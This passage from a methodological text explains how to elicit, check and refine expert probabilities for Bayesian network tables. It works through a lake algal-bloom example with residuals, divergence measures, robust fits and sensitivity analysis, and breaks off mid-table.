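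Shared errors do not cancel, so if the ecologist overestimates every row by 0.05, the overall probability will be 0.05 too high. Errors grow when the calculation multiplies judgments. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that two factors that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high.

MacGregor and Armstrong tested when breaking a problem into parts makes estimates more accurate. They asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying estimates of the parts. The calculated answers were more accurate for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions. For the annual number of US car accidents, the typical error was a factor of 93 for direct estimates and 1.9 for calculated ones. The calculated answers were less accurate for three of the four smaller quantities. For the annual number of Argentine immigrants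 to the US, where the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, the typical error rose from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47.

These were quantities rather than probabilities, but MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers, such as one in ten million, to cause similar difficulties. If they are right, a network should help most with the probability of a rare accident, and less with the overall frequency of blooms in a familiar lake, which is easier to judge directly.

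The evidence from real forecasts is less favourable to decomposition. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 students to forecast events such as the pound falling below one dollar within two months. The students judged combinations of events directly, and also gave the marginal and conditional probabilities needed to calculate the same forecasts. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. The students also forecast combinations directly about as well as they forecast single events, although the case for decomposition assumes that single events are easier. The students were untrained, so the result may not apply to specialists. It is still a reason not to assume that the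 network's probability is better just because it was calculated.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, suggest that the researchers' way of dividing the problems may not have matched how the students thought about them. They recommend letting experts break a problem down in their own way. They also report that neither the 1988 study nor one in 1994 found a relationship between people's coherence and their calibration. However, Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, cite research in which giving more weight to coherent judges made a group's combined probabilities more accurate.

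For diagnostic questions, direct estimates seem about as accurate as estimates calculated with Bayes' theorem. Burns and Pearl asked 107 engineering undergraduates questions such as whether they and their mothers had blue eyes. They then asked 58 graduate students to estimate the proportions. Some estimated how many students with blue-eyed mothers had blue eyes, and others how many blue-eyed students had blue-eyed mothers. Bayes' theorem converts either set of estimates into the other, and the undergraduates' answers gave the true values. Across 12 relationships, with four conditional probabilities for each, the direct and calculated estimates differed significantly in accuracy in nine cases, and the calculated ones were better in five of those. If a doctor's direct diagnosis differs from the network's, this study gives no general reason to prefer the network.

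A review published online, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, looked for evidence that forecasters benefit from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. It relies mainly on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and others, who found surprisingly few studies with a control group that made direct forecasts. Most of the positive results were for time series, where forecasters estimated, for example, the trend and seasonal effects separately. Lawrence and others also warned that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people out. The review also mentions some critics' claim that multiplying a chain of probabilities reliably gives answers that are too low. That criticism applies less to a complete CPT, which does not follow a single chain.

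One reader replied that sports forecasters successfully estimate a team's chance of winning a tournament from its chances in each match. Another pointed out that people who break a question down also spend more time on it, so even a positive result might only show the value of effort. The same reader thought that an imposed structure could distract people from better ways of dividing the problem. The review proposed a small experiment to test whether decomposition helps, in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each of about 70 questions, decomposing a random selection of them.

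The experiments do not consistently favour either side, so the analyst has to consider what the expert has had a chance to learn. Wright, Bolger and Rowe stress the importance of regular feedback, which helps explain why weather forecasters are so well calibrated. An ecologist who has watched the lake for 40 summers has learned 40 times whether it had a bloom, but only three or four of those summers would have had high nutrients and still water without warmth. This is a good reason to trust the 0.12 more than the 0.80. For a reactor accident that no one has seen, there is more reason to trust the assessments of the components, because engineers may have plenty of experience with them and none with the accident.

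### A nuclear safety network

Some networks deal with outcomes that are hard to count or observe. *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) describes one designed to help an independent assessor judge the specification of a computer system for a nuclear plant. The assessor would normally observe 15 of its 28 variables, such as the designers' reputation and the apparent thoroughness of the manufacturer's checks.

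The hardest table was for the performance of the design process, which could be unsatisfactory, OK or good. It had three parents with three states and two parents with two states, so it had 108 rows and needed 216 numbers. Littlewood and colleagues did not start with the numbers. They first asked the expert to put the parents in order of importance:

1. Quality of the requirements
2. Past competence of the designers
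3. Complexity of the problem
4. Adequacy of project resources
5. Benefit from following design guidelines

The expert then filled in 27 rows for the combinations of the three most important parents, assuming that resources were adequate and the guidelines had helped. The expert compared these rows in pairs and small groups and adjusted them until the trends looked right.

For the two minor parents, the expert agreed to verbal rules. For example, inadequate resources should matter more when the problem is more complex, and neither minor parent should matter if the designers' past competence was low. Littlewood and colleagues turned these rules into a small adjustment that moves a fraction k of the probability of "OK" and "good" to "unsatisfactory" if a minor parent is unfavourable. The fraction for inadequate resources depends on two of the other parents.

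| Designers' past competence | Complex problem | Moderate problem | Simple problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Good | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The fraction for guidelines that did not help is 0.1 for designers of average competence and 0 for the others. If both parents are unfavourable, the fractions combine as

k = 1 − (1 − k_resources)(1 − k_guidelines).

Suppose a row for average designers and a complex problem has probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 for unsatisfactory, OK and good performance. If both minor parents are unfavourable, k is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. The probabilities of OK and good performance then fall to 0.27 and 0.16, and the probability of unsatisfactory performance rises to 0.57.

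The method replaces 216 numbers with 54 and a few fractions, and the analyst can compare the result with the expert's own rules. One rule was that resources matter more than guidelines, yet the fractions for both are 0.1 when average designers have a simple problem. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the adjustment is also partly arbitrary. They could also have made the outlook worse by taking probability away from "good" only.

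With the network complete, the expert could examine consequences that were hard to foresee from the tables. Littlewood and colleagues entered a series of imagined cases, ordered roughly from the least to the most favourable evidence, and plotted the network's conclusions. In the first case, the probability that the specification was "awful" was 0.15. In the second, the manufacturer's checks looked good instead of unsatisfactory and the designers had one previous successful system instead of none, but the probability of "awful" rose to 0.46. This may be reasonable, because the expert had defined "awful" as having obvious problems and "unsatisfactory" as having problems that are hard to identify, and better checks could make problems more obvious. It could also be a mistake in a table. Only the expert can say which, and the question might not have come up without the chart.

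In another case, four reports about the requirements were enough to make it certain that the requirements were of poor quality. Littlewood and colleagues traced this to zeros in the expert's tables. They also calculated how changing the fractions for the minor parents would affect the conclusions, which is a form of sensitivity analysis.

Littlewood and colleagues note that experts may find their detailed beliefs contradict their overall ones, and that either could be wrong. They also warn that the questions may lead experts to adopt new beliefs. This makes it hard to tell whether an expert who accepts a chart recognises a long-held opinion or has just been persuaded. They described their network as a first, unvalidated version, and had only preliminary signs that building it helped the expert clarify his thinking. In a similar project, the analyst could ask the expert to write down probabilities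 for a few of the imagined cases before showing the chart, to have independent judgments to compare with it.

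## Measuring fit and consistency

Once the ecologist has given all eight probabilities and a few holistic judgments, the analyst can compare them in several ways. The checks that need the fewest assumptions are best done first, because a mistake that a simple check would catch can distort all the later checks.

1. Each row adds up to 1.
2. No entry is missing or impossible.
3. The rows follow any ordering the expert has accepted (dominance).
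4. Repeated questions get similar answers.
5. The residuals from the filling rule are small.
6. The rule predicts the held-back rows.
7. The network's results are close to the expert's holistic judgments.

Checks 1 to 4 use only the expert's answers. Checks 5 and 6 also assume that the filling rule suits the table, and check 7 assumes that the network's structure and parent probabilities are correct.

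### Sums and impossible values

Row sums are easiest to correct while the expert is still present. In *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, the researchers checked during the session that each expert's probabilities added up to 100%. Small discrepancies are normal if experts estimate each entry separately. Barons and colleagues asked their food security experts for all 48 entries and rescaled the rows afterwards.

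Rescaling is harmless for rounding errors, but it spreads larger ones across the row. Suppose an expert means 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, but the second number is entered as 0.40. The row adds up to 1.2, and dividing by 1.2 gives 0.42, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08, so all four entries are wrong. If the child variable is yes/no and the software calculates the second entry from the first, the row always adds up to 1, so checking the sum can't reveal an error.

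Impossible values include numbers below 0 or above 1. The analyst should also look for blanks, untouched default values, and entries of exactly 0 or 1 that do not follow from a definition. According to *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, none of the studies it reviewed reported how many individual questions went unanswered. One of those studies compared the experts' comments with their numbers and found that an expert had written "I don't know, this isn't my area of research" but given extremely certain probabilities.

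### Dominance

If the ecologist agrees that high nutrients and still water, like warmth, favour blooms, adding any condition should never lower the probability. Checking this only requires comparing rows that differ in exactly one condition, which gives twelve pairs, up from four for warmth alone. NS and WNS, at 0.80 and 0.50, remain the only pair that fails. A table with four three-state parents has 216 pairs of rows that differ by one step in one parent, and a spreadsheet can check them all immediately.

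For a child with more than two ordered states, *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2012) compares cumulative probabilities. Moving a parent to a higher state must not increase the probability that the child is in any given state or a lower one. In the paper's example, the probabilities of the lowest, middle and highest states change from 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 to 0, 0.55 and 0.45. The cumulative probabilities fall from 0.25 to 0 and from 0.60 to 0.55, so the condition holds, even though the most likely state drops from the highest to the middle. Checking only the most likely state would wrongly flag a violation here. It would also miss a fall in the probability of a bloom from 0.40 to 0.10, because "no bloom" is the more likely state in both cases.

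An analyst can apply the same check to the network's conclusions. Van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2008) did this in *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts* for a network that detects swine fever in pigs. Five signs of illness, including fever and an unsteady gait, gave 32 combinations and 80 pairs to compare. Four pairs broke the expected order, all when abnormal faeces were added to an unsteady gait and general illness. The largest drop in probability was only from 0.017 to 0.014.

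The researchers wrote these four pairs on cards describing two pigs and asked two independent vets which pig was more likely to have the virus in its blood. Both vets chose the pig with the extra sign, so the network was wrong. But the vets could easily think of cases in which an extra sign does not make an infectious disease more likely. An expert who says that warmth favours blooms may be thinking of typical summers, so the analyst has to ask whether this also holds when the water is still and rich in nutrients.

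### Repeated questions

An expert's two answers to the same question can differ a lot. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, three of four experts answered the same questionnaire again after four and a half months. For one group of patients, a standard measure of agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.22, where 0.6 would have been moderate agreement. For another group, two experts gave answers that implied negative correlations, contradicting what they had said before. Three experts are too few for a reliable estimate of consistency, and correlations are probably harder to judge than the probabilities in a row of a conditional probability table.

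The second question can also take a different form. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes experts who rated how much each source of uncertainty affected a conclusion, then distributed poker chips to show how much they would pay to remove it. For the lake, the analyst could first ask for a probability, then for a number of summers out of 20.

### Residuals from the filling rule

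The analyst can find the residuals for the whole table by fitting the additive log-odds rule to all eight rows with least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. Each condition holds in half of the rows, so its effect is the average log-odds of the rows with the condition minus the average of the rows without it. For warm water, this is −1.26 − (−1.91), or about 0.66. The effects of high nutrients and still water are 2.34 and 1.52, and the starting value is −3.84. For high nutrients and still water together, the rule gives −3.84 + 2.34 + 1.52 = 0.02, a probability of 0.50. The ecologist's 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, so the residual is 1.37.

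The last two columns of the table below show the residuals when the analyst fits the rule to four rows and holds back the others.

| Conditions that hold | Ecologist | Rule fitted to all rows | Residual | Residual if fitted to none, W, N and S | Residual if fitted to none, WN, WS and NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.05 | fitted | fitted |
| W | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.74 | fitted | 1.49 |
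| N | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.69 | fitted | −1.39 |
| S | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.62 | fitted | −1.25 |
| W and N | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 | fitted |
| W and S | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.07 | −0.24 | fitted |
| N and S | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 2.64 | fitted |
| W, N and S | 0.50 | 0.66 | −0.67 | −0.20 | −1.35 |

In the fit to all eight rows, four other rows also have residuals between 0.62 and 0.75 in size, although nothing is wrong with them. An analyst who queried every residual above 0.5 would query five of the eight answers.

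These residuals arise because the fit spreads one error across several rows. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all eight answers. The row's own answer has weight ½, the three rows that differ in one condition have weight ¼ each, the three that differ in two have weight 0, and the one that differs in all three has weight −¼. If the answer for high nutrients and still water is too high by e, the fitted value for that row rises by e/2, leaving a residual of only e/2. The fitted values for N, S and WNS rise by e/4, so their residuals fall by e/4, and the residual for W rises by e/4.

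An error of 2.74 would therefore give a residual of 1.37 for high nutrients and still water, and residuals of about 0.68 in size for the other four rows. None of the eight actual residuals differs from this pattern by more than 0.07.

A joint effect of two parents usually leaves a different pattern of residuals from a single wrong number. If nutrients and still water reinforced each other at any temperature, both NS and WNS would be higher than the rule allows, which would add amounts of equal size to all eight residuals. The lake's residuals do not show this pattern. But a joint effect that disappeared in warm water would produce the same pattern as one wrong number, so the residuals alone are not enough to prove that the ecologist made a mistake.

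### Held-back rows and holistic judgments

The problem is much clearer when the analyst fits the rule to the four rows with at most one condition. The rule then predicts three of the held-back answers to within 0.24 and misses the fourth by 2.64. But this result depends on which rows the analyst holds back. If the analyst instead fits the rule to the balanced array of none, WN, WS and NS, it reproduces the 0.80 exactly and misses four correct answers by 1.25 to 1.49. A large error on a held-back row shows that the row conflicts with the fitted rows, but the wrong answer could be in either. Leaving out each row in turn avoids the need to choose a single set of rows to hold back.

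The last comparison is with the ecologist's holistic judgment that the lake has a bloom in 12% of summers. The network gives 17.6%, so the residual is −0.45. This is smaller in magnitude than the residuals of the four sound rows in the full fit, and would not attract much attention by itself.

Replacing the ecologist's table with the rule's values barely reduces the gap, because the overall probability is still 17.1%. The rule lowers the entry for high nutrients and still water from 0.80 to 0.50 but raises the entries for N, S and WNS. Smoothing a table with a filling rule can therefore hide a faulty answer while keeping most of its effect on the network.

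### Summarising the fit of a table

Researchers often summarize how much two tables differ with one number. The simplest is the mean absolute difference, the average size of the difference between the expert's entries and the rule's. For the lake's full fit, it is 0.08.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the expert's distribution P with the rule's distribution Q, one row at a time:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

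where the sum covers the states of the child. For high nutrients and still water, it is

0.80 × ln(0.80/0.505) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.495) = 0.19.

The average over all eight rows is 0.037. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms instead, which make every value 1.44 times larger, so the analyst has to check the base before comparing results from different papers.

The third measure is the percentage of rows in which the expert and the rule agree on the most likely state. When all three conditions hold, the ecologist gives both states equal probability. Van der Gaag and colleagues break such ties by choosing the lower state, here "no bloom". The ecologist and the rule then disagree only in that row. They agree in the other seven, including the row with 0.80, where the rule also makes a bloom slightly more likely than not.

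None of these results looks alarming, even though one entry is off by 0.30 and its row accounts for 63% of the total divergence. The average divergence is lower than the 0.05 that InterBeta achieved with parent weights on the food security table.

One bad row is even harder to detect from averages in a larger table. Suppose a rule matches an expert perfectly in 71 rows of a yes/no table, but gives 0.20 instead of 0.80 in the 72nd. That row has a divergence of 0.83, but the average divergence is only 0.012, the mean absolute difference is 0.008 and the agreement is 99%. For comparison, the best version of InterBeta had an average divergence of 0.03 on the 72-row polar bear table. Blomaard and colleagues warn that the average can be low even when single probabilities differ greatly, so an analyst should also report the worst row.

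The measures can also disagree about which row fits worse. InterBeta without weights gives the same distribution for two rows of the food security table, because each row has one parent in its worst state and the other two in their best. Physical access to food is good in both rows.

| Row | High security | Marginal | Low | Very low | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: poor availability, high income | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
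| Experts: good availability, low income | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| InterBeta: both rows | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 | |

The high-income row has twice the divergence of the low-income row, but the experts and the rule agree on the most likely state only in the high-income row. Agreement on the most likely state matters most if users will see only that state. If the network uses the probabilities in further calculations, the divergence is more informative.

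Barons and colleagues also used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in a row. For a yes/no child, this is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

### Differences near 0 and 1

The choice of measure matters most when probabilities are very small or very large.

| Expert | Rule | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds | Divergence |
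|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.31 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 6.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.27 | 0.05 |

If the second line were the risk of an accident, the rule's probability would be ten times the expert's. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.01 and have the same divergence as 0.50 and 0.56, and only the log-odds show a large disagreement.

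The last two lines contain the same two probabilities in opposite order, but the divergence is five times larger when the rule gives a probability near zero to something the expert considers possible. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) points out that the divergence can be arbitrarily large even when two distributions differ only slightly.

If the rule gives a probability of 0, the divergence is infinite. Hassall and colleagues' scoring rule would cause this in the lake's first row, where it gives 0 and the ecologist said 0.02. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) avoids this by adding 0.00000001 to every probability and rescaling. The divergence for the lake's row is then 0.27, but adding 0.0001 instead makes it 0.09, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

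*Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) provides another reason to use log-odds. If an analyst changes one row of a yes/no table by d on the log-odds scale, the odds of any event in the network change by at most a factor of e^d, whereas a small change in probability does not guarantee a small change in those odds. Lowering the ecologist's 0.80 to 0.50 changes the log-odds by 1.39, so no odds in the network can change by more than a factor of four.

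Thresholds for discussing a disagreement raise the same issue. In *Integrating Surveillance and Stakeholder Insights to Predict Influenza Epidemics* (Sahin, Phung and colleagues, 2026), five experts discussed any estimates that differed by more than 20%. If this means percentage points, estimates of 0.40 and 0.61 would prompt discussion but 0.02 and 0.15 would not, although the second pair is much further apart in log-odds (2.16, against 0.85 for the first pair).

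### What "fits" can mean

A table can "fit" in three senses: the filling rule reproduces the expert's answers, the answers are coherent, or the probabilities are accurate. Residuals and divergences measure only how well the rule reproduces the answers. If the ecologist had overestimated the log-odds of every row by 1, the additive rule's starting value would rise by 1 and the residuals would stay the same, but the probability of a bloom with no conditions present would be 0.05 instead of 0.02. Conversely, a perfectly accurate table would fit the rule badly if the conditions interacted.

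Row sums and holistic judgments test coherence. If the ecologist also supplied the frequencies of the conditions, 0.12 and 0.176 are contradictory answers to the same question. A violation of dominance only conflicts with something else the ecologist believes, and is not incoherent.

Wright and colleagues compare coherence to the reliability of a measuring instrument. A metre rule that is really 99 cm long gives consistent but wrong measurements, and an elastic one gives inconsistent measurements. They argue that an incoherent expert cannot be systematically well calibrated, although two studies found no link between coherence and calibration. Experience of a subject does not guarantee coherence. Self-rated snooker experts were more coherent than novices, but professional restaurant managers gave probabilities for the causes of a restaurant's failure that did not add up correctly.

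An analyst can test directly whether the table matches the world by comparing it with recorded cases. Wright and colleagues conclude that when no outcomes are available, the analyst can only make sure that the judgments are coherent.

### Validity tests without data

In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) describe further tests that an analyst can use. They developed the tests while building a network of passenger processing at Australian airports. The tests are based on seven types of validity from psychometrics, which has long dealt with things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. The analyst applies them separately to the network's structure, the states of its variables and its probabilities, and then to the behaviour of the whole network.

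| Type of validity | Question | Example for the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit into existing research? | Do studies of blooms consider similar conditions? |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Do other ecologists find the eight probabilities reasonable? |
| Content | Does it include every relevant factor and state? | Does the definition of "warm" leave out any temperatures? |
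| Concurrent | Does part of it match the same part of a related network? | Does a network for fish deaths have a similar bloom table? |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Is it similar to a network for blooms in reservoirs? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of other systems? | Is it different from a network for water shortages? |
| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system would? | Is a bloom most likely when all three conditions hold? |

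The lake's table fails the predictive test in the last line because its highest probability is in the row without warm water. The test is an extreme-conditions test, which uses situations where the right behaviour is easy to predict. In the airport network, for example, if no passengers arrive, the probability that none are processed should be 1.

Face validity, or whether a network looks right to experts, is the most common test and the weakest. Analysts often ask the same experts who built the network. Pitchforth and Mengersen, who note that experts rarely disagree with their own judgments, recommend having one group build the network and another judge it. If there are too few experts for this, the analyst can ask them to assess their own answers as a rival would.

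They also suggest a kind of Turing test, in which experts see several versions of a model and try to pick out the genuine one. For the lake, the analyst could give other ecologists several copies of the table with different entries for high nutrients and still water. If the ecologists consistently chose a version with a much lower number, their choice would be evidence against the 0.80.

The framework sets no scores that a network must reach to pass. Pitchforth and Mengersen describe validity as a matter of accumulating evidence, and they had not yet applied the full set of tests to their airport network. Comparisons with other models also depend on how those models were built. If two networks rely on the same experts or publications, they may agree because they share mistakes.

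## Choosing which assessments to set aside

When the analyst fits the additive log-odds rule to all eight rows of the lake's table, five answers have residuals larger than 0.5, although only one of them is faulty. Querying all five would take up the ecologist's time and might talk the ecologist out of four good answers. The following procedure narrows the choice:

1. Refit the rule without each assessment in turn.
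2. Rank the assessments by how far each one lies from the value that the others predict for it.
3. Work out how much the worst ones affect the network's conclusions.
4. Set aside the worst one that matters, and refit the rule to the rest.
5. Repeat until the fit meets a stopping rule that the analyst wrote down before starting.

Setting an assessment aside only takes it out of the fit until the expert has examined it. The original number stays on record.

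### Leaving out one row at a time

Because a wrong answer pulls the fit towards itself, She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, recommend comparing each suspect value with a fit that leaves it out. The analyst can get this leave-one-out residual without refitting, from

leave-one-out residual = r/(1 − h),

where r is the ordinary residual and h is the row's leverage, the weight of the row's own answer in its fitted value. In the lake's table every row has a leverage of 0.5, so every residual doubles. For high nutrients and still water, it rises from 1.37 to 2.74. The other seven rows predict a probability of 0.21 there, and the ecologist said 0.80.

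The last column below shows how much the lake's overall probability of a bloom would change if the analyst replaced the ecologist's number with the prediction.

| Conditions that hold | Ecologist | Prediction from the other seven rows | Leave-one-out residual | Change in overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.022 | −0.10 | 0.000 |
| W | 0.08 | 0.019 | 1.49 | −0.009 |
| N | 0.10 | 0.308 | −1.39 | +0.019 |
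| S | 0.05 | 0.155 | −1.25 | +0.022 |
| W and N | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| W and S | 0.15 | 0.169 | −0.14 | +0.003 |
| N and S | 0.80 | 0.206 | 2.74 | −0.053 |
| W, N and S | 0.50 | 0.794 | −1.35 | +0.018 |

Four good answers have large residuals because the predictions for those rows rely on the 0.80. Once the analyst sets the 0.80 aside and refits, the largest leave-one-out residual among the other seven rows is 0.16. The analyst should therefore remove one row at a time instead of removing every row whose residual exceeds a cut-off.

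Leverage changes the ranking when it differs between rows. In the earlier example, the ecologist assessed only the rows with no conditions, W alone, N alone, S alone and all three conditions, and gave 0.90 instead of 0.10 for high nutrients. The row with no conditions had the largest ordinary residual, −1.15, although its answer was correct. Its leverage is 0.5, and the other four rows each have leverage 0.875. The leave-one-out residuals are therefore −2.30 for the row with no conditions and 4.59 in absolute value for each of the others. The row with no conditions no longer ranks first, but the other four now tie for the largest residual.

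This method does not work for a row with a leverage of 1. For example, if only one assessed row has warm water, the rule sets the effect of warmth to match that answer exactly, and the effect cannot be estimated without that row.

Giving more weight to confident answers also raises their leverage. Low Choy, James and Mengersen (2009), in *Expert elicitation and its interface with technology*, describe Elicitator, a program that fits a regression to an expert's probabilities for individual cases and can weight each case by the expert's certainty. If the ecologist were very sure of the 0.80 and the analyst gave it four times the weight of the other answers, its leverage would rise to 0.8 and its ordinary residual would fall to 0.55. Four good answers would have residuals of about 1.1. The leave-one-out residual would still be 2.74, because the prediction does not use the suspect answer.

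### When two answers are wrong

Statisticians call it masking when errors hide each other, and swamping when errors make good values look bad. Suppose the ecologist had also given 0.94 instead of 0.50 for all three conditions, so that two answers were about 2.7 too high in log-odds. All eight leave-one-out residuals would then be between 1.25 and 1.52 in size, and the largest would be for warm and still water, where the answer is correct. The table would also pass the dominance check, since 0.94 is higher than 0.80.

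According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), the amount of masking depends on the two points' residuals, their leverages, and each point's weight in the other's fitted value. In the lake's table, rows that differ in one condition have a weight of ¼ in each other's fitted values, so two errors in the same direction in such rows partly cancel.

The analyst can look for such pairs by leaving out two rows at a time, which takes 28 fits. In this example, four of the 28 would match the remaining six answers almost perfectly, and each points to a different pair that could be wrong. The two answers for summers with both high nutrients and still water could be too high, as could the two for summers with neither. Or the two answers for summers with high nutrients but without still water could be too low, as could the two for still water without high nutrients. A real joint effect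 of nutrients and still water would produce the same numbers, and the analyst cannot calculate which explanation is right from only eight rows.

### Fits that resist bad answers

The analyst can instead keep every row and use a fitting method that is less sensitive to a single bad answer. Least squares gives large residuals a lot of influence because it squares them, whereas least absolute deviations minimizes the sum of the residuals' absolute values. For the lake's table, several fits tie for the smallest sum, but they all give the row for high nutrients and still water a probability between 0.21 and 0.25, and no other row has a residual above 0.24.

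Huber's method is a compromise. For a residual t and a limit λ chosen by the analyst, the penalty is

t²/2 if |t| ≤ λ, and λ|t| − λ²/2 if |t| > λ.

Once a row's residual exceeds the limit, its influence on the fit stops growing. With a limit of 0.5, the rule gives a probability of 0.30 for high nutrients and still water. That row's residual is 2.24, and all the others are below 0.32. Both methods find the faulty answer in one step.

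They are less reliable when there are several errors in rows with high leverage. She and Owen tested a method equivalent to Huber's on an artificial data set of 75 cases, in which the first ten are outliers. It flagged cases 11 to 14, which were good, and none of the ten outliers. With any other limit, it would still have flagged the four good cases and would very likely have missed the outliers. Their own method, which completely removes the influence of a case once its residual is large enough, identified exactly the right ten, but it needs a reasonable first fit. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) reports a similar contrast on simulated data, where ordinary regression missed outliers (masking) and flagged good cases (swamping), while a newer robust method did neither.

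A CPT seldom has that many cases. In the lake example with two errors, the total absolute misfit is about 5.5 under each of the four explanations, so tiny differences in the other answers would determine which explanation least absolute deviations selected. A robust fit is useful as a check on the leave-one-out residuals. If both point to the same row, the analyst has little reason to suspect masking by a few errors, though both methods can fail together.

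### How much an entry matters

An odd answer may have no practical effect. One-way sensitivity analysis measures the effect by changing one table entry while keeping all other rows fixed. If the child has more than two states, the analyst usually rescales the other entries in the row proportionally so that the row still adds up to 1.

For an overall probability, the result is a straight line. If x is the entry for high nutrients and still water,

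P(bloom) = 0.104 + 0.09x.

The slope is 0.09 because such summers make up 9% of the total. Lowering the entry from 0.80 to 0.21 therefore lowers the probability of a bloom from 0.176 to 0.123. The analyst needs the size of the possible error as well as the slope. The entries for no conditions and for still water alone have slopes of 0.21, more than twice as steep, but replacing them with their predictions would change the result much less.

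The slope also depends on the question. If a user already knows that the water is still and rich in nutrients, but not whether it is warm, the slope for the same entry is 0.6.

Once the network has evidence to take into account, the line usually becomes a curve. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) gives the general result that an updated probability is a ratio of two linear functions of the entry:

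f(x) = (ax + b)/(cx + d).

For example, the probability that the water was warm in a summer with a bloom is

P(W | bloom) = 0.0802/(0.1039 + 0.09x).

It is 0.46 when the entry is 0.80 and 0.65 when the entry is 0.21. The slope at 0.80 is −0.23, so an analyst who extrapolated from it would expect only 0.59 when the entry is 0.21.

Van der Gaag and Renooij (2013), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, found a more extreme case in the oesophagus network. One entry was 0.07, and its slope for one patient was 0.53 in size, but the slope would have been 4.74 if the entry had been 0.02. They therefore recommend examining entries whose slope is above 1 and also entries close to the bend in the curve, where the slope passes 1.

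If users only need the most likely outcome, the slope can be the wrong measure. Van der Gaag and Renooij propose the admissible deviation, which is how far an entry can move in each direction before the most likely outcome changes. In the lake example, the most likely outcome given a bloom is that the water was not warm. This changes if the entry falls below 0.63, so the admissible deviation downwards is 0.17. The next table gives three entries from the oesophagus network, each for a different patient.

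| Entry | Assessment | Slope for one of the stages | Change that alters the most likely stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan shows nearby metastases when there are none | 0.02 | 2.07 | rise of 0.15 |
| Polypoid tumour of 5 to 10 cm has reached the muscle layer but no further | 0.20 | 0.32 | fall of 0.10 |
| CT scan shows invasion of the middle of the chest when no organ is invaded | 0.05 | 1.34 | fall of 0.002 |

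The first entry has the steepest slope but would have to be more than eight times as high to change the stage. No expert could assess the third accurately enough to rule out a change. *Sensitivity analysis for threshold decision making* (Van der Gaag and Coupé, 2000) applies the same idea to decisions that depend on whether a probability crosses a threshold. If the lake's managers would act whenever the overall probability of a bloom was above 0.15, their decision would change once the entry fell below about 0.51.

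Earlier research had suggested that Bayesian networks are highly insensitive to errors in their numbers. Van der Gaag and Renooij's results contradict this for the oesophagus network and suggest that sensitivity varies between applications. Before they entered any evidence, 206 of the network's 932 entries affected the probability of a stage. With data from individual patients, as many as 826 did. An analyst who checks only the probabilities before evidence is entered could therefore miss most of the entries that matter in use.

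Programs can do these calculations quickly. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) mentions bnmonitor, which plots the curves, and YODO, which calculates the slopes exactly. Rohmer notes that one-way analysis is local, because the other entries stay at their original values. Analysts can vary two entries together, but the analysis becomes unmanageable with more than a few. As an alternative, Rohmer describes variance-based methods, which vary all the entries at once.

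### Refining the table in steps

Sensitivity analysis can also guide the elicitation from the start. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, propose that experts first give quick, rough probabilities with deliberately wide plausible intervals. The analyst varies each entry, and each pair of entries, within these intervals to find those with the largest effects. For those entries, the analyst asks whether better information exists, such as further literature, a panel of experts or a slower elicitation method, and whether it is worth obtaining. The experts reassess the selected entries and the cycle repeats. It ends when the network behaves satisfactorily, when further work is no longer worthwhile, or when nobody knows enough to improve the numbers.

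Coupé and colleagues use a small coma network to show why the intervals matter. The last column below is the slope multiplied by the interval's width.

| Entry | Assessment | Plausible interval | Slope for the probability of coma | Plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
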